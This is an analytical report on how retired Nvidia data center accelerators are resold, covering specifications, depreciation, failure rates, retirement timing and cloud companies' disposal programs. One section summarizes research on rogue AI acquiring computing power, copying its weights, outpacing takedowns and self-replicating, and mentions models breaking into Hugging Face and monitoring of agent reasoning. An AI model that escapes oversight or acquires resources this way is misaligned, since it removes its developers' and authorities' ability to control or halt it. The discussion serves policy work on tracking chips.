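# Resale of Retired Data Center AI Chips: Channels, Records and Volumes

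## Retired AI chips and why their resale matters

Data center operators replace AI chips that still work, and some of those chips are resold. In October 2026 the equipment seller Core 4 Solutions offered 9,600 used Nvidia A100s on eBay, in 300 server racks, for $59.7 million. Tom's Hardware reported in *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* that the price included ground shipping.

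In the trade behind such a listing, an operator retires a machine, a specialist firm or a trader takes it away, and a new buyer, sometimes several sales later, switches it on again. Most buyers use this trade to get computing power cheaply. Resale also matters for AI safety because buyers who own their chips, unlike renters, do not depend on a provider who can watch what the chips are doing and cut them off.

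### What the chips do

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, which consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. The accelerators that matter for resale are mainly Nvidia's data center GPUs (graphics processing units). An AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that its developer sets during training. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download and run the model, and it is called an open-weight model. Running a trained model is called inference.

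Memory size determines whether a model fits on a chip. At the common 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB for its weights, plus working space. Two 80 GB H100s can hold the weights, as can nine 16 GB V100s with 4 GB to spare. Compressing the weights to 8 or 4 bits reduces the memory they need to a half or a quarter, with some loss of accuracy.

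Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves numbers from its memory to its arithmetic units, determines how fast a single user gets an answer. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for each token the chip must read all of an ordinary model's weights. For a model with 8 billion parameters, or 16 GB of weights, a V100 moving 900 GB per second can produce at most about 56 tokens per second for one user. An H100 moves roughly 3,350 GB per second and can reach about 210.

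Arithmetic speed is measured in teraflops, or trillions of operations per second. Each token requires about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion for the same small model. At its peak of 125 teraflops, a V100 could in principle do the arithmetic for 7,800 tokens per second, so its arithmetic units are almost idle when it serves one user. Operators therefore serve many users together, so that one pass through the weights yields a token for each of them. With enough users, arithmetic becomes the limit. Arithmetic speed matters so much in training because training needs about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference and processes trillions of tokens.

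When a model is too big for one chip, engineers split it across several, and the speed of the links between them also matters. Nvidia rates the V100's dedicated link, NVLink, at 300 GB per second and the standard PCIe expansion slot at 32 GB per second. NVLink usually comes with an SXM module, an accelerator that plugs into a special server board instead of a PCIe slot, so a buyer of used SXM modules also needs the matching boards.

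Old chips are weaker on all these counts, but a buyer can make up for much of that by using more of them. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster of 128 V100s entirely from second-hand parts, for a small fraction of the purchase price of new hardware, and ran language models on it for a year.

### Four generations compared

| Chip | Released | Memory | 16-bit speed | Power draw | H100-equivalents |
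|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 16 or 32 GB | 125 teraflops | 300 W | 0.13 |
| A100 | 2020 | 40 or 80 GB | 312 teraflops | 400 W | 0.32 |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 GB | 989 teraflops | 700 W | 1 |
| B200 | 2024 | 180 GB | 2,250 teraflops | 1,000 W | 2.3 |

These are peak ratings for the SXM modules and exclude the doubled speeds that Nvidia also advertises for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. A model name can cover several products. The PCIe V100, for example, comes in 112-teraflop and 130-teraflop versions, both of which draw 250 watts. Cao and colleagues date the 16 GB V100 to May 2018, but the datasheet (Nvidia, 2017) is from July 2017.

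The last column converts each chip into H100-equivalents, which measure its peak 16-bit speed relative to one H100. A V100 counts as 125 / 989, or about 0.13, and an A100 as 312 / 989, or about 0.32. The 300-rack eBay listing comes to roughly 3,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, so the listing was about 0.02% of the world's stock. The stock has since grown. Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the accelerators it makes with Google, reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

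Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, bases its own version of the unit on 8-bit speeds. The group explains in *AI Chip Sales* that this choice rarely changes the result, because halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. The V100 is an exception because its matrix units handle only 16-bit numbers, so an 8-bit count would rank it lower.

Epoch AI also calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications, and for old chips the imperfection is large. Eight V100s have about the same peak arithmetic speed as one H100. Even in the 16 GB version, they hold 128 GB of memory between them, against the H100's 80 GB, and their combined memory bandwidth is more than twice as high. But they draw 2,400 watts to the H100's 700, and they can work as one machine only if the links between them are fast enough. A rating of 0.13 H100-equivalents therefore understates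 a V100's usefulness to someone who needs room for a large model and overstates its worth to someone who pays for electricity. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index that adds memory and communication between chips to the comparison. H100-equivalents are still more convenient for adding up large, mixed stocks of hardware, but they don't measure what a particular set of old chips can run.

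### Who handles a chip

Nvidia sells most of its data center accelerators as parts of larger systems. A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro mounts them, typically eight to a machine, and sells the machines to operators. The largest operators, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, are called hyperscalers. Neoclouds are smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rent out accelerators. Each operator has a refresh cycle, the interval at which it replaces one generation of hardware with the next. An old generation can stay in service long after a new one arrives. SiliconANGLE (2026) described both the A100 and the H100 as still in heavy use in July 2026.

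When a machine leaves the data center, the operator may hand it to an IT asset disposition (ITAD) firm, which collects retired equipment, wipes the data from it, and resells or recycles it. The operator may also sell it to a broker, who trades used equipment, often without testing or refurbishing it. ITAD firms also sell to brokers, and brokers sell to each other. Marketplaces connect these sellers with buyers. eBay is the best known, but others are more specialized. For example, Compute Exchange, which began by matching AI teams with reserved GPU capacity from more than 100 cloud providers, opened a marketplace for the hardware itself in July 2026.

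The final buyer may be a small cloud company, a university group or a private individual with a server at home. For safety, the kind of buyer matters less than whether anyone vetted them. A sale is on the open market if someone can buy the chips without being vetted by the original owner or the manufacturer. A hyperscaler that moves old A100s to another of its own data centers is not making an open-market sale. Neither is a neocloud that returns leased servers to the leasing company, unless that company then resells them.

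### Rogue AI and the rental provider

A rogue AI is an AI system that runs and acquires resources outside the control of its developer or any other responsible person. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) takes its central idea from *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by the evaluation group METR: future systems might acquire computing resources, copy their weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Barnett adds that such a system might spread widely and still be unable to do large-scale harm, so the concern is with systems that are also capable of that harm.

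Renting is the obvious way for a program to get computing power, because the whole transaction happens online, but it leaves the program dependent on the provider. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that earns enough to pay for its own operation but still has a "choke point", because shutting down the instance it runs on can disable it, however much money it has. In the paper's next stage, the agent spreads copies over many hosts. The population of copies survives if new ones start faster than others can take the old ones down (λ_spawn > λ_takedown in the paper's notation). Every copy still runs on someone else's machine, and providers who share information and act quickly raise the takedown rate.

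AI companies rely on the same kind of control over their own systems. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI uses an AI system to read its agents' reasoning and alert staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Those staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says the system would have paged its security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Such a pause works only on machines that the company runs or can reach.

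People who own their AI hardware don't need a cloud provider. Police could still seize a privately owned server, and a utility could cut its power, but they would have to find it first. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) makes the general point that authorities must know where AI hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down. A cloud company knows where its machines are, but once a chip has been resold a few times, perhaps nobody knows where it is.

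Research since METR's threat model has made part of the worry more concrete. In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five frontier models on RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that covers obtaining resources, copying out model weights, installing copies on new computers and keeping them running. None of the five posed a credible threat of self-replication, though they managed many of the components and were improving rapidly. That finding is now out of date, because *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported tests in which openly available models that need only one A100 or two H100s copied themselves. A rogue frontier system would probably need substantially more hardware.

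Barnett argues that inference is much harder to restrict than training, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on a cluster of only a few. The same paper puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte. Holding them takes at least six B200s, or thirteen A100s or H100s with 80 GB each, so "a few" is fair for the newest chips but somewhat low for used ones. Still, thirteen accelerators fit in two ordinary eight-chip servers, which a small company could easily buy and house.

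*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, from the American research organization RAND, warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. It urges governments to improve information sharing, including the tracking of computing resources. In October 2025, RAND ran an exercise called *Infinite Potential*, in which participants played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of the first things they needed to do was establish who or what was behind the attack. Barnett cites another RAND study, from 2025, on what might remain if ordinary shutdown failed: disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, or trying to switch off the global internet. Barnett doubts that even these would be enough. Knowing who owns which chips seems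 a modest precaution compared with these measures.

None of this shows that a rogue AI would buy retired chips, and there are decent reasons to think it would try other things first. Hardware needs a building, electricity, cooling and people to install and repair it. Any of those people could become suspicious, talk to the police or shut the hardware down, so an AI that bought chips to escape its provider would depend on its helpers instead. The published scenarios mostly involve cloud servers. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) lists physical infrastructure and labour among the resources that an escaped agent might accumulate, but in its worked example the agent copies itself to outside cloud servers. Qu and colleagues likewise have their agents rent new hosts. Buying chips looks like a later step, for a system that already has money and willing or unwitting human partners.

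The objection is much weaker if a person is involved from the start. Someone who wants to run a dangerous model, or host a rogue one, can sign for a server and plug it in like any other customer. Cheaper hardware also lets more people do this. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models actors who weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it, and finds that falling costs steadily enlarge the group with an incentive to acquire it. Sytsma's model covers AI capabilities in general, but used accelerators are one way those costs fall.

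Retired chips are only one source of privately owned computing power, since anyone with enough money can try to buy new ones. But Barnett judges that new production is considerably easier to track than chips that have already been sold and distributed, because so few factories make them. Measured by performance, the vast majority of AI chips now sit in relatively few large data centers, where they are easy to find, and resale moves some of them out. Barnett concedes that nobody knows how much dispersal would be too much, but argues that the absolute number of untracked chips could matter even if their share of the total stays small.

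How much the resale of retired accelerators adds to the danger therefore depends on two things. The first is whether resale records are good enough for an investigator to trace a chip from its serial number, or from the operator that retired it, to its current holder. The second is whether operators will sell many capable accelerators on the open market when they refresh their hardware, or will keep them running, move them elsewhere or scrap them.

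## When and why operators retire accelerators

Operators can measure an accelerator's life in four ways, with different results. Its accounting life is the period over which the owner spreads its cost. Its physical life ends when it breaks. Its software support ends when Nvidia leaves it out of new releases. Its economic life ends when the owner could make more money without it. An A100 that a cloud company bought in 2020 and depreciated over six years had no accounting value left by the end of 2026. Yet it very probably still worked, and customers were signing contracts that ran until 2029 to rent chips like it.

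Most working chips leave the data center when their economic life ends. The other three lifespans matter mainly because people often mistake them for economic life.

### Accounting life

A company that buys servers deducts their cost from profit over their useful life, the number of years it expects to use them. Most large buyers use straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount every year. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) gives the example of a company that buys $1 billion of GPU servers. It would charge about $167 million a year over six years or $200 million a year over five, so the shorter life lowers yearly profit by about $33 million even though the cash spent and the machines are the same. On the six-year schedule, the servers' book value (their cost minus the depreciation so far) falls to $500 million after three years and to zero after six.

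Sean also collected the useful lives in the companies' latest annual reports:

| Company | Useful life of servers | Most recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | None stated |
| Alphabet | Generally 6 years | None stated |
| Amazon | 6 years, but 5 for a subset | Subset cut from 6 to 5 years in January 2025 |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | Most servers raised to 5.5 years in January 2025 |
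| CoreWeave | 6 years | Raised from 5 years in January 2023 |

None of these reports lists GPUs separately, so the figures cover AI machines and ordinary servers together. Microsoft's range is too wide to be very informative. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, calls it opaque and assumes six years.

Amazon lengthened its servers' useful life from five years to six at the start of 2024. A year later it returned some servers and networking equipment to five years, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. The change increased its 2025 depreciation by $1.4 billion and reduced its net income by $1.0 billion. On the same day, Meta lengthened its servers' useful life, which cut its depreciation for the year by $2.92 billion. Both companies buy many AI servers, so estimating useful life clearly involves a good deal of judgment. According to theCUBE Research, the big cloud companies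 had largely settled on six years by 2023, before most of their spending on AI, so the norm is based mainly on experience with other kinds of server.

The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that operators depreciate their chips over too many years. Fortune (2025) quoted him calling stretched depreciation schedules "one of the most common frauds in the modern era" and reported an estimate that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Burry reasons that Nvidia now releases a new architecture roughly every year, so a chip loses most of its value well before it is five or six years old. If he is right, operators may also want to retire their chips years earlier than the schedules imply.

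Executives at Nvidia, CoreWeave and Microsoft have responded that old chips still earn money. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that A100s sold six years earlier were still running at full utilization. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, said that when a contract for a batch of H100s expired, the company immediately rebooked them at 95% of the original price. In November 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that better software can keep old hardware productive for longer. All three have an interest in making this case, though Intrator's claim is about an actual price.

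In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) thinks this evidence doesn't settle the dispute, because a chip can still work, and even be fully booked, while earning much less than it did when new. Rajgopal separates several values that the two sides tend to mix up. Book value is what remains of the historical cost. Value in use is what the chip will earn in the owner's business, and exit value is what a buyer would pay for it today. Replacement value is the current price of the same computing capability, which may be far below book value when new chips are much better.

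Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, accepts a six-year depreciation period but objects to charging the same amount each year. In the example, an operator bought an H100 in the second half of 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage. After running costs, the chip earned $32,500 in the first year, $17,800 in the second and $14,700 in the third. Zeoli expects about $12,000 in each of the next three. About half of the six-year total arrives in the first two years, while straight-line depreciation charges $6,667 every year. Charging more at the start would lower reported profits while a fleet is young and growing, without changing the assumed life. This seems a better criticism than Burry's, since it doesn't depend on chips becoming useless after two or three years.

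These depreciation schedules don't require operators to retire their chips. Once a chip is fully depreciated, its owner records no further expense for its purchase, and whatever it earns above its running costs is profit. A company that retires Zeoli's $40,000 H100 after four years still has $13,333 of book value to write off, unless a sale covers it, which may make some managers slower to sell. But the purchase money is already spent, so an operator gains by selling only when someone else will pay more for the chip than it can still earn where it is.

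### Physical life

A widely repeated claim is that data center GPUs last one to three years. Sayers (2026) repeated it in August 2026 in *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*, and blamed constant use, heat and poor maintenance. Zeoli traces the claim to a single 2024 post that quoted an unnamed architect at Alphabet. The software engineer Sean Goedecke is suspicious of the quote because he thinks someone who knew how often GPUs fail in Google's data centers would have given the actual rate.

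Records from working fleets point to much longer lives. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. Its staff replaced 4 of 448 A100s in 895 days and 2 of 608 H100s in 146 days. To turn these counts into yearly rates, divide them by the chip-years of operation:

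- A100: 448 × 895 / 365 ≈ 1,100 chip-years, and 4 / 1,100 ≈ 0.36% a year
- H100: 608 × 146 / 365 ≈ 243 chip-years, and 2 / 243 ≈ 0.82% a year

Six replacements are too few to give a precise rate. If failures are random, the A100 count is consistent with a rate of about 0.1% to 0.9% a year, and the H100 count with 0.1% to 3%. Delta's GPUs are also used less heavily than those in a commercial training cluster, with average utilization of 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s. Cui and colleagues note that most of the serious memory errors on Delta's A100-generation hardware came during testing, before regular service, and that staff probably replaced the few weak chips responsible.

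A larger sample comes from Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,756 V100s. In *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, Oles, Schmedding and colleagues (2024) searched Summit's logs from January 2020 to May 2022 for double-bit errors. The V100's memory can correct one flipped bit in a word of data but can only detect two, and the program then crashes. Only 112 of the V100s, or 0.4%, had such an error. (Zeoli cites the same result but gives the period as five and a half years, when the logs cover less than two and a half.) Thirty-three chips had more than one, and staff decommissioned eleven of those. The paper doesn't give a replacement rate for the whole machine, and V100s also fail for reasons unrelated to memory, so the 0.4% is not an overall failure rate. It does show that double-bit errors were concentrated in a few chips.

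It is less clear whether hard use wears out a chip. Oles and colleagues found that chips on Summit with heavier lifetime use were more prone to later memory corruption, but that high temperatures mattered little. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors*, a 2025 study of A100s in three supercomputers, found no strong correlation between errors and temperature, power or utilization. It also found that V100s and A100s have similar memory errors. The H100 may age differently. On Delta, its memory had uncorrectable errors about three times as often per chip as the A100's, though the rest of the chip was more reliable.

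People most often contrast these low rates with a figure of 9% a year, derived from Meta's training of a language model on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of that training. According to Zeoli's breakdown, faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and GPU memory caused 72. Those 220 interruptions equal 1.34 for every hundred chips over 54 days, or about 9 for every hundred over a year.

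But Meta counted interruptions to a job. All the chips in such a job work in step, so a fault in any one stops the whole run. Engineers then restart from the last saved copy, and the faulty chip often returns to work after a reset. Cui and colleagues describe one H100 on Delta that had a double-bit error and crashed a user's program. Staff took its server out of service and reset it so that the chip could replace the bad row of memory with a spare. The recovery took 19 hours, and Meta would have counted the incident as a GPU failure.

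One bad machine can also cause many interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 37 interruptions involving corrupted numbers in a later Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers.

Over six years, a constant yearly failure rate of 0.36% leaves about 98% of the chips working, 0.82% leaves 95%, and 9% leaves only 57%. The rate may not stay constant, however, and none of the data cover old chips. Summit's V100s and Delta's A100s had run for no more than about four years when their records ended, and the records for Delta's H100s span less than five months. The evidence for later years is mostly company statements. Zeoli reports that Alphabet's infrastructure chief said in October 2025 that TPUs seven and eight years old were running at full utilization. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen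 Huang, put a GPU's life at eight years or more, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* (2026). Old chips in full use show that some last that long, but not how many of the original batch have failed. Even so, all of this is hard to reconcile with a normal life of one to three years, and most accelerators that operators retire for business reasons should still work.

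### Cloud retirement dates and software support

Cloud companies announce in advance when they will stop renting out an old type of machine. These notices are the best public evidence of when an operator considers a generation of chips ready to retire.

| Chip | Released | Azure (Microsoft) | Google Cloud | AWS (Amazon) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | 2014 | Retired after about 7 years | Retired after about 7 years | No date established |
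| P100 | 2016 | 6 September 2023 | 21 September 2026 | No date established |
| V100 | 2017 | 30 September 2025, later in some regions | No date established | No date established |
| A100 | 2020 | None announced as of September 2025 | No date established | No server retired as of February 2026 |

The two Google dates and the K80's age at Azure come from Zeoli, who seems to count ages from the start of a cloud service rather than from the chip's release. The rest of the Azure column is better documented. Microsoft's *Migrate your NCv2 series virtual machines by September 6, 2023* announced a one-year extension for the P100 service. Microsoft closed its V100 series, NCv3, in most regions in September 2025 but let customers in some regions continue until February, March or June 2026. After the deadline, it stops any remaining virtual machines and ends billing for them.

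These dates depend heavily on the operator. Google rented out the P100 for three years longer than Microsoft did. The hardware also doesn't necessarily leave the data center when the rental service ends. The operator may keep the chips for its own work, or may have been removing them for years as demand shrank.

The A100 had no confirmed retirement date at any of the three cloud providers. Naili (2025), in *Clarification Needed*, asked on Microsoft's support forum whether Azure was about to retire it, and a Microsoft moderator replied that the company had announced no such plan. Goedecke cites the head of AWS as saying in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. AWS had been renting them out since 2020, so some could have been more than five years old by then.

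Software support follows a separate timetable. Most AI software for Nvidia GPUs depends on CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on them. Zeoli notes that CUDA 13.0, released in August 2025, dropped support for Volta, the V100's generation. Developers can't use the current version to build programs for the V100, and prebuilt AI packages that need CUDA 13 won't run on it.

A V100 that ran a model under CUDA 12 can still run it after the change, and its owner can keep using the old version indefinitely. But the owner gradually loses access to faster routines, support for new model designs, and eventually security fixes. A skilled team can replace some of this by adapting the code itself. Staying on an old version is a real nuisance for a cloud company with thousands of customers who expect current software, while someone who runs one model on a fixed setup may hardly notice.

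Even cloud companies don't always retire chips when software support ends. Google was still renting out P100s, a generation older than the V100, more than a year after CUDA 13 appeared.

### When replacement pays

For an operator with spare power and space, an old chip is worth keeping as long as its rent exceeds the cost of running it. Zeoli puts the A100's rent in 2026 at $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and the cost of electricity and data center space at about $0.40. Zeoli estimates that the rent has been falling about 18% a year. If it kept falling at that rate from about $1.30, the middle of the range, it would reach $0.40 in almost six years.

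A V100 has a smaller margin over its running costs. If rent were proportional to peak arithmetic speed, a V100 would rent for 0.13 of the H100's $2.35 an hour, or about $0.30. It would cost about the same to run, if running costs scale with power draw. A100s rent for more than their arithmetic speed would suggest, and perhaps V100s do too, but their margin would still be thin at best.

The calculation changes if the site has no power left. A new chip can then go in only when an old one comes out, so the real cost of the old chip includes the income that a newer one would earn from the same electricity. Let *R* be a chip's yearly rent, *p* its power draw in kilowatts, and *C* the yearly cost of buying the new chip, meaning its price spread over its life. Replacement pays when:

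*R*(new) / *p*(new) − *R*(old) / *p*(old) > *C*(new) / *p*(new)

The left side is the extra revenue from each kilowatt, and the right side is what the operator pays each year to get it. The old chip's purchase price is left out because that money is already spent. Running costs are also left out because electricity and space cost roughly the same per kilowatt for either chip.

Here is the rule applied to an operator who owns A100s and is considering new H100s. The calculation uses the chips' rated power and assumes that customers pay for 6,132 hours a year, or 70% of the time. It spreads the H100's cost, $40,000 as in Zeoli's example, over six years.

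| | A100, already owned | H100, new |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip | 0.4 kW | 0.7 kW |
| Chips per kilowatt | 2.5 | 1.43 |
| Rent per chip-hour | $1.30 | $2.35 |
| Yearly rent per kilowatt | $19,900 | $20,600 |
| Yearly purchase cost per kilowatt | $0 | $9,500 |

The H100s would bring in about $700 more per kilowatt and cost $9,500, so the operator would do better to keep the A100s. Even at the bottom of Zeoli's range, $1.02 an hour, the gain would be only about $5,000. The H100 does nearly twice as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt, but customers don't pay proportionally more for it.

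A newer chip is more likely to justify replacing the A100s. If a B200, which draws 1 kilowatt, cost an assumed $60,000 with its share of the server, each year it would have to earn the $19,900 that the A100s bring in plus $10,000 toward its own purchase. That requires a rent of about $4.90 an hour. Paying 10% interest on the purchase would raise the required rent to about $5.50. Selling the A100s at roughly $6,200 per chip, the price Core 4 Solutions was asking on eBay with servers included, would lower it by almost 60 cents. A strong resale market therefore gives operators a reason to retire chips earlier.

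The example ignores the power used by servers and cooling, so a kilowatt actually supports fewer chips of either kind. It also ignores the weeks of lost income while hardware is swapped. The building may be the greatest difficulty because, as Rajgopal points out, new chips may need different power and cooling. An operator whose old hall can't take B200s doesn't have the choice the formula describes, and may do best to fill the hall with A100s for as long as anyone will rent them.

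### Why old chips stayed in service in 2026

Until late 2025, falling rental prices seemed to support predictions of early retirement. An H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. According to Zeoli, the spot price, for rentals without a long commitment, was $4.77 by mid-2024 and $3.60 by early 2025. Most observers expected Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, which includes the B200, to push the price of older chips down further.

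The market then turned, and the price of a one-year H100 contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The research firm bases its index on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, and checks the answers against actual transactions. It has an interest in the market because it helps arrange some of those transactions, but Zeoli's later figures also suggest a rise, with the spot price at $2.75 in mid-September.

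SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand for inference, especially from AI agents that work through long, multi-step tasks. Supply was also short. Memory had become so expensive that server makers raised their prices, and some operators delayed or abandoned new data centers. Buyers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September 2026. AI companies that might have moved to newer machines instead renewed their H100 contracts, some for four more years, so those chips did not return to the rental market.

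The shortage also kept some chips competitive for training longer than the usual account predicts. SiliconANGLE describes chips as competitive for training only while they are the newest, for one or two years, then used for inference in years three and four and for lighter work after that. According to SemiAnalysis, H100s still offered the best value for some training jobs in early 2026, more than three years after their release.

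In August 2026 CoreWeave's Intrator told investors that the company had signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, and that pricing for earlier generations was "at or above where it was years ago". Tom's Hardware calculates that the contract will still be earning money nine years after the A100's debut. The chips under contract are probably newer than that. Nvidia made A100s until 2024, according to Goedecke, and one from that year would be about five years old when the contract ends. The deal is good evidence that a customer expects A100s to be worth renting in 2029, and it keeps those chips off the resale market until then. It is weak evidence about the A100s of operators who have no such customer.

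SemiAnalysis concludes that higher rents extend the economic life of existing GPUs. This is true where there is room for both old and new chips, because the rent has further to fall before it reaches the running cost. At a site short of power, however, higher rents can justify replacing the old chips. Suppose the B200 in the earlier example rents for $5 an hour, a little too low to justify replacing the A100s at 10% interest. If all rents double and the B200's purchase price stays the same, the extra revenue per kilowatt doubles from about $10,700 to $21,500, exceeding the $13,800 that the new chip costs each year. In early 2026 some customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on AWS's spot market. Those prices would have far more than justified replacing A100s, if an operator could have found the B200s and a suitable building for them.

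Operators kept their A100s in 2026 partly because they couldn't get enough better chips. A larger supply of new chips, or weaker demand, could lead them to retire A100s within a year or two, starting with those not under long contracts. The retirements might still be spread out over time. *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) reports Nadella's explanation that Microsoft had begun to space out its purchases so that its chips would not all become obsolete at the same time.

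## What cloud companies do with retired accelerators

When an operator switches off a working server, it can move the machine to lighter work, keep the parts as spares, sell the machine or its parts, return them to the manufacturer, or destroy them. Microsoft, Google and Amazon first look for a use inside the company, then sell some of what is left and recycle the rest. They publish large totals for the parts they reuse and sell, but the totals don't show how many are accelerators.

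Moving a machine to lighter work is the hardest option for outsiders to detect, because the hardware may never leave the building. For example, an operator can stop renting out its A100s and use them to run small models for its own products. Google's *Driving circularity through waste minimization efforts* lists internal transfers, upgrades and reused parts among the ways the company keeps its machines in use longer. After such a transfer, the operator must still choose among the other options later.

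### Microsoft's Circular Centers

Microsoft sorts its retired servers in Circular Centers, dedicated areas on its data center campuses. The first opened in Amsterdam in March 2020, and centers in Dublin and Boydton, Virginia, followed in January 2022. In its first year, the Amsterdam center received 7% of the servers Microsoft retired worldwide. In 2022, Microsoft expected to raise the share passing through such centers to more than 80% within 18 months.

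Software called the Intelligent Disposition and Routing System (IDARS) uses machine learning to sort arriving hardware and decide where each part goes. It holds a plan for every piece of hardware, from the supplier to final disposal. Workers at the center then get instructions for each item, including how to protect any customer data on it.

Cloud companies take many of their retired servers apart. Harvested parts have to pass the same tests as new ones, and Microsoft uses some of them to repair servers that are still running. According to Microsoft's *Four pillars of a successful circular datacenter hardware program*, published in 2025, a part is worth harvesting if it is available in large numbers, sells for a good price and is easy to remove. Microsoft starts with parts it can no longer buy new. If a valuable part is difficult to remove, selling the whole machine may make more sense.

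The paper doesn't cover what happens to accelerators under these rules. An SXM module seems worth harvesting because it is valuable and unscrews from its board, but an operator needs few spares. If a company retired half of a fleet of 200,000 A100s, the 100,000 still running would need about 360 spares a year at the A100 replacement rate on the Delta supercomputer, which is about 0.36% a year. Even at a rate of 9%, which counts interruptions rather than dead chips, they would need 9,000. The company would have to keep most of the retired chips running somewhere, store them, sell them or scrap them. Once a whole generation is out of service, the company no longer needs spares for it.

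Microsoft sells surplus parts to the original manufacturers and to IT asset disposition (ITAD) firms. It built an online platform, the Circularity Hub, where ITAD firms it has vetted can bid on parts. After workers harvest a batch, Microsoft lists it on the platform and notifies the firms, and the highest bidder gets the batch.

Microsoft vets everyone who can bid on the Circularity Hub, so a sale there is not an open-market sale. The vetting probably keeps out careless recyclers and firms that can't handle large volumes. But the winning bidder is usually a reseller, and it can sell accelerators to customers who haven't met Microsoft's requirements. Microsoft requires its buyers to document how they disposed of each batch, and it uses their reports to calculate, by weight, how much it reused and recycled.

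Microsoft reused more than 3.2 million components inside and outside the company in the fiscal year that ended in June 2024. It credits its Circular Centers with recovering at least 30% more value from its old hardware, which gives it a financial reason to keep selling.

In 2022 Microsoft described its best-known target as reusing 90% of its cloud hardware by 2025. The later paper says the company met the goal a year early, but describes it as reusing *or recycling* 90%. Servers shredded for their metal count toward the second version, so meeting it doesn't show how many working parts were reused. Separate figures are available for the Amsterdam pilot, where 83% of "critical parts" were reused and 17% were recycled.

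Microsoft has passed decommissioned servers to schools for skills training, and a company in Asia has put its old memory cards into electronic toys and gaming systems. Microsoft was also working with the makers of its network devices to return old ones to them. None of these examples involves accelerators.

### Google's and Amazon's programs

Google takes retired machines apart in what it calls its reverse supply chain. Gassmann and Ellis report in *What we've learned in 10 years of data center circularity* that the company harvested about 8.8 million components for reuse or resale in 2024. More than 3 million of these were hard drives, which Google wiped before reuse or resale.

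Google's *Innovating across our operations and supply chain* reports that in 2025 more than 7.5 million components went to building new machines, upgrading existing ones and supplying spares. Daoud (2026), an analyst of the ITAD industry, cites the company's newest environmental report in *What Google’s latest report means for ITAD*, writing that Google resold 2.6 million components that year and more than 54 million since 2015. Daoud approves of Google putting internal reuse before resale, but points out that it doesn't report how it tracks components after they leave its custody.

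The drop from 8.8 million to 7.5 million may only reflect a change in what Google counts, because the 2024 figure includes components for resale and the 2025 figure is described as internal reuse. If the 7.5 million excludes the 2.6 million resold components, the total for 2025 was about 10.1 million, and Google resold about a quarter of it. If the 7.5 million includes them, Google resold about a third. Resale was slow in 2025 compared with the 11-year average of almost 5 million components a year (54 million in total). Google may have kept more parts because memory and other components had become expensive to replace.

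Amazon sends its old hardware to its re:Cycle Reverse Logistics hubs. According to Amazon, staff there first wipe everything that stores data. Technicians then take the racks apart, look for damage, make small repairs, and test the parts, sometimes under conditions that simulate the stress of a working data center. Parts that pass go back to Amazon's data centers. The components the hubs prioritize for reuse include GPUs, power supplies, memory modules, network switches and fiber optics. In 2025 Amazon also began using robots made by the startup Molg to take servers apart.

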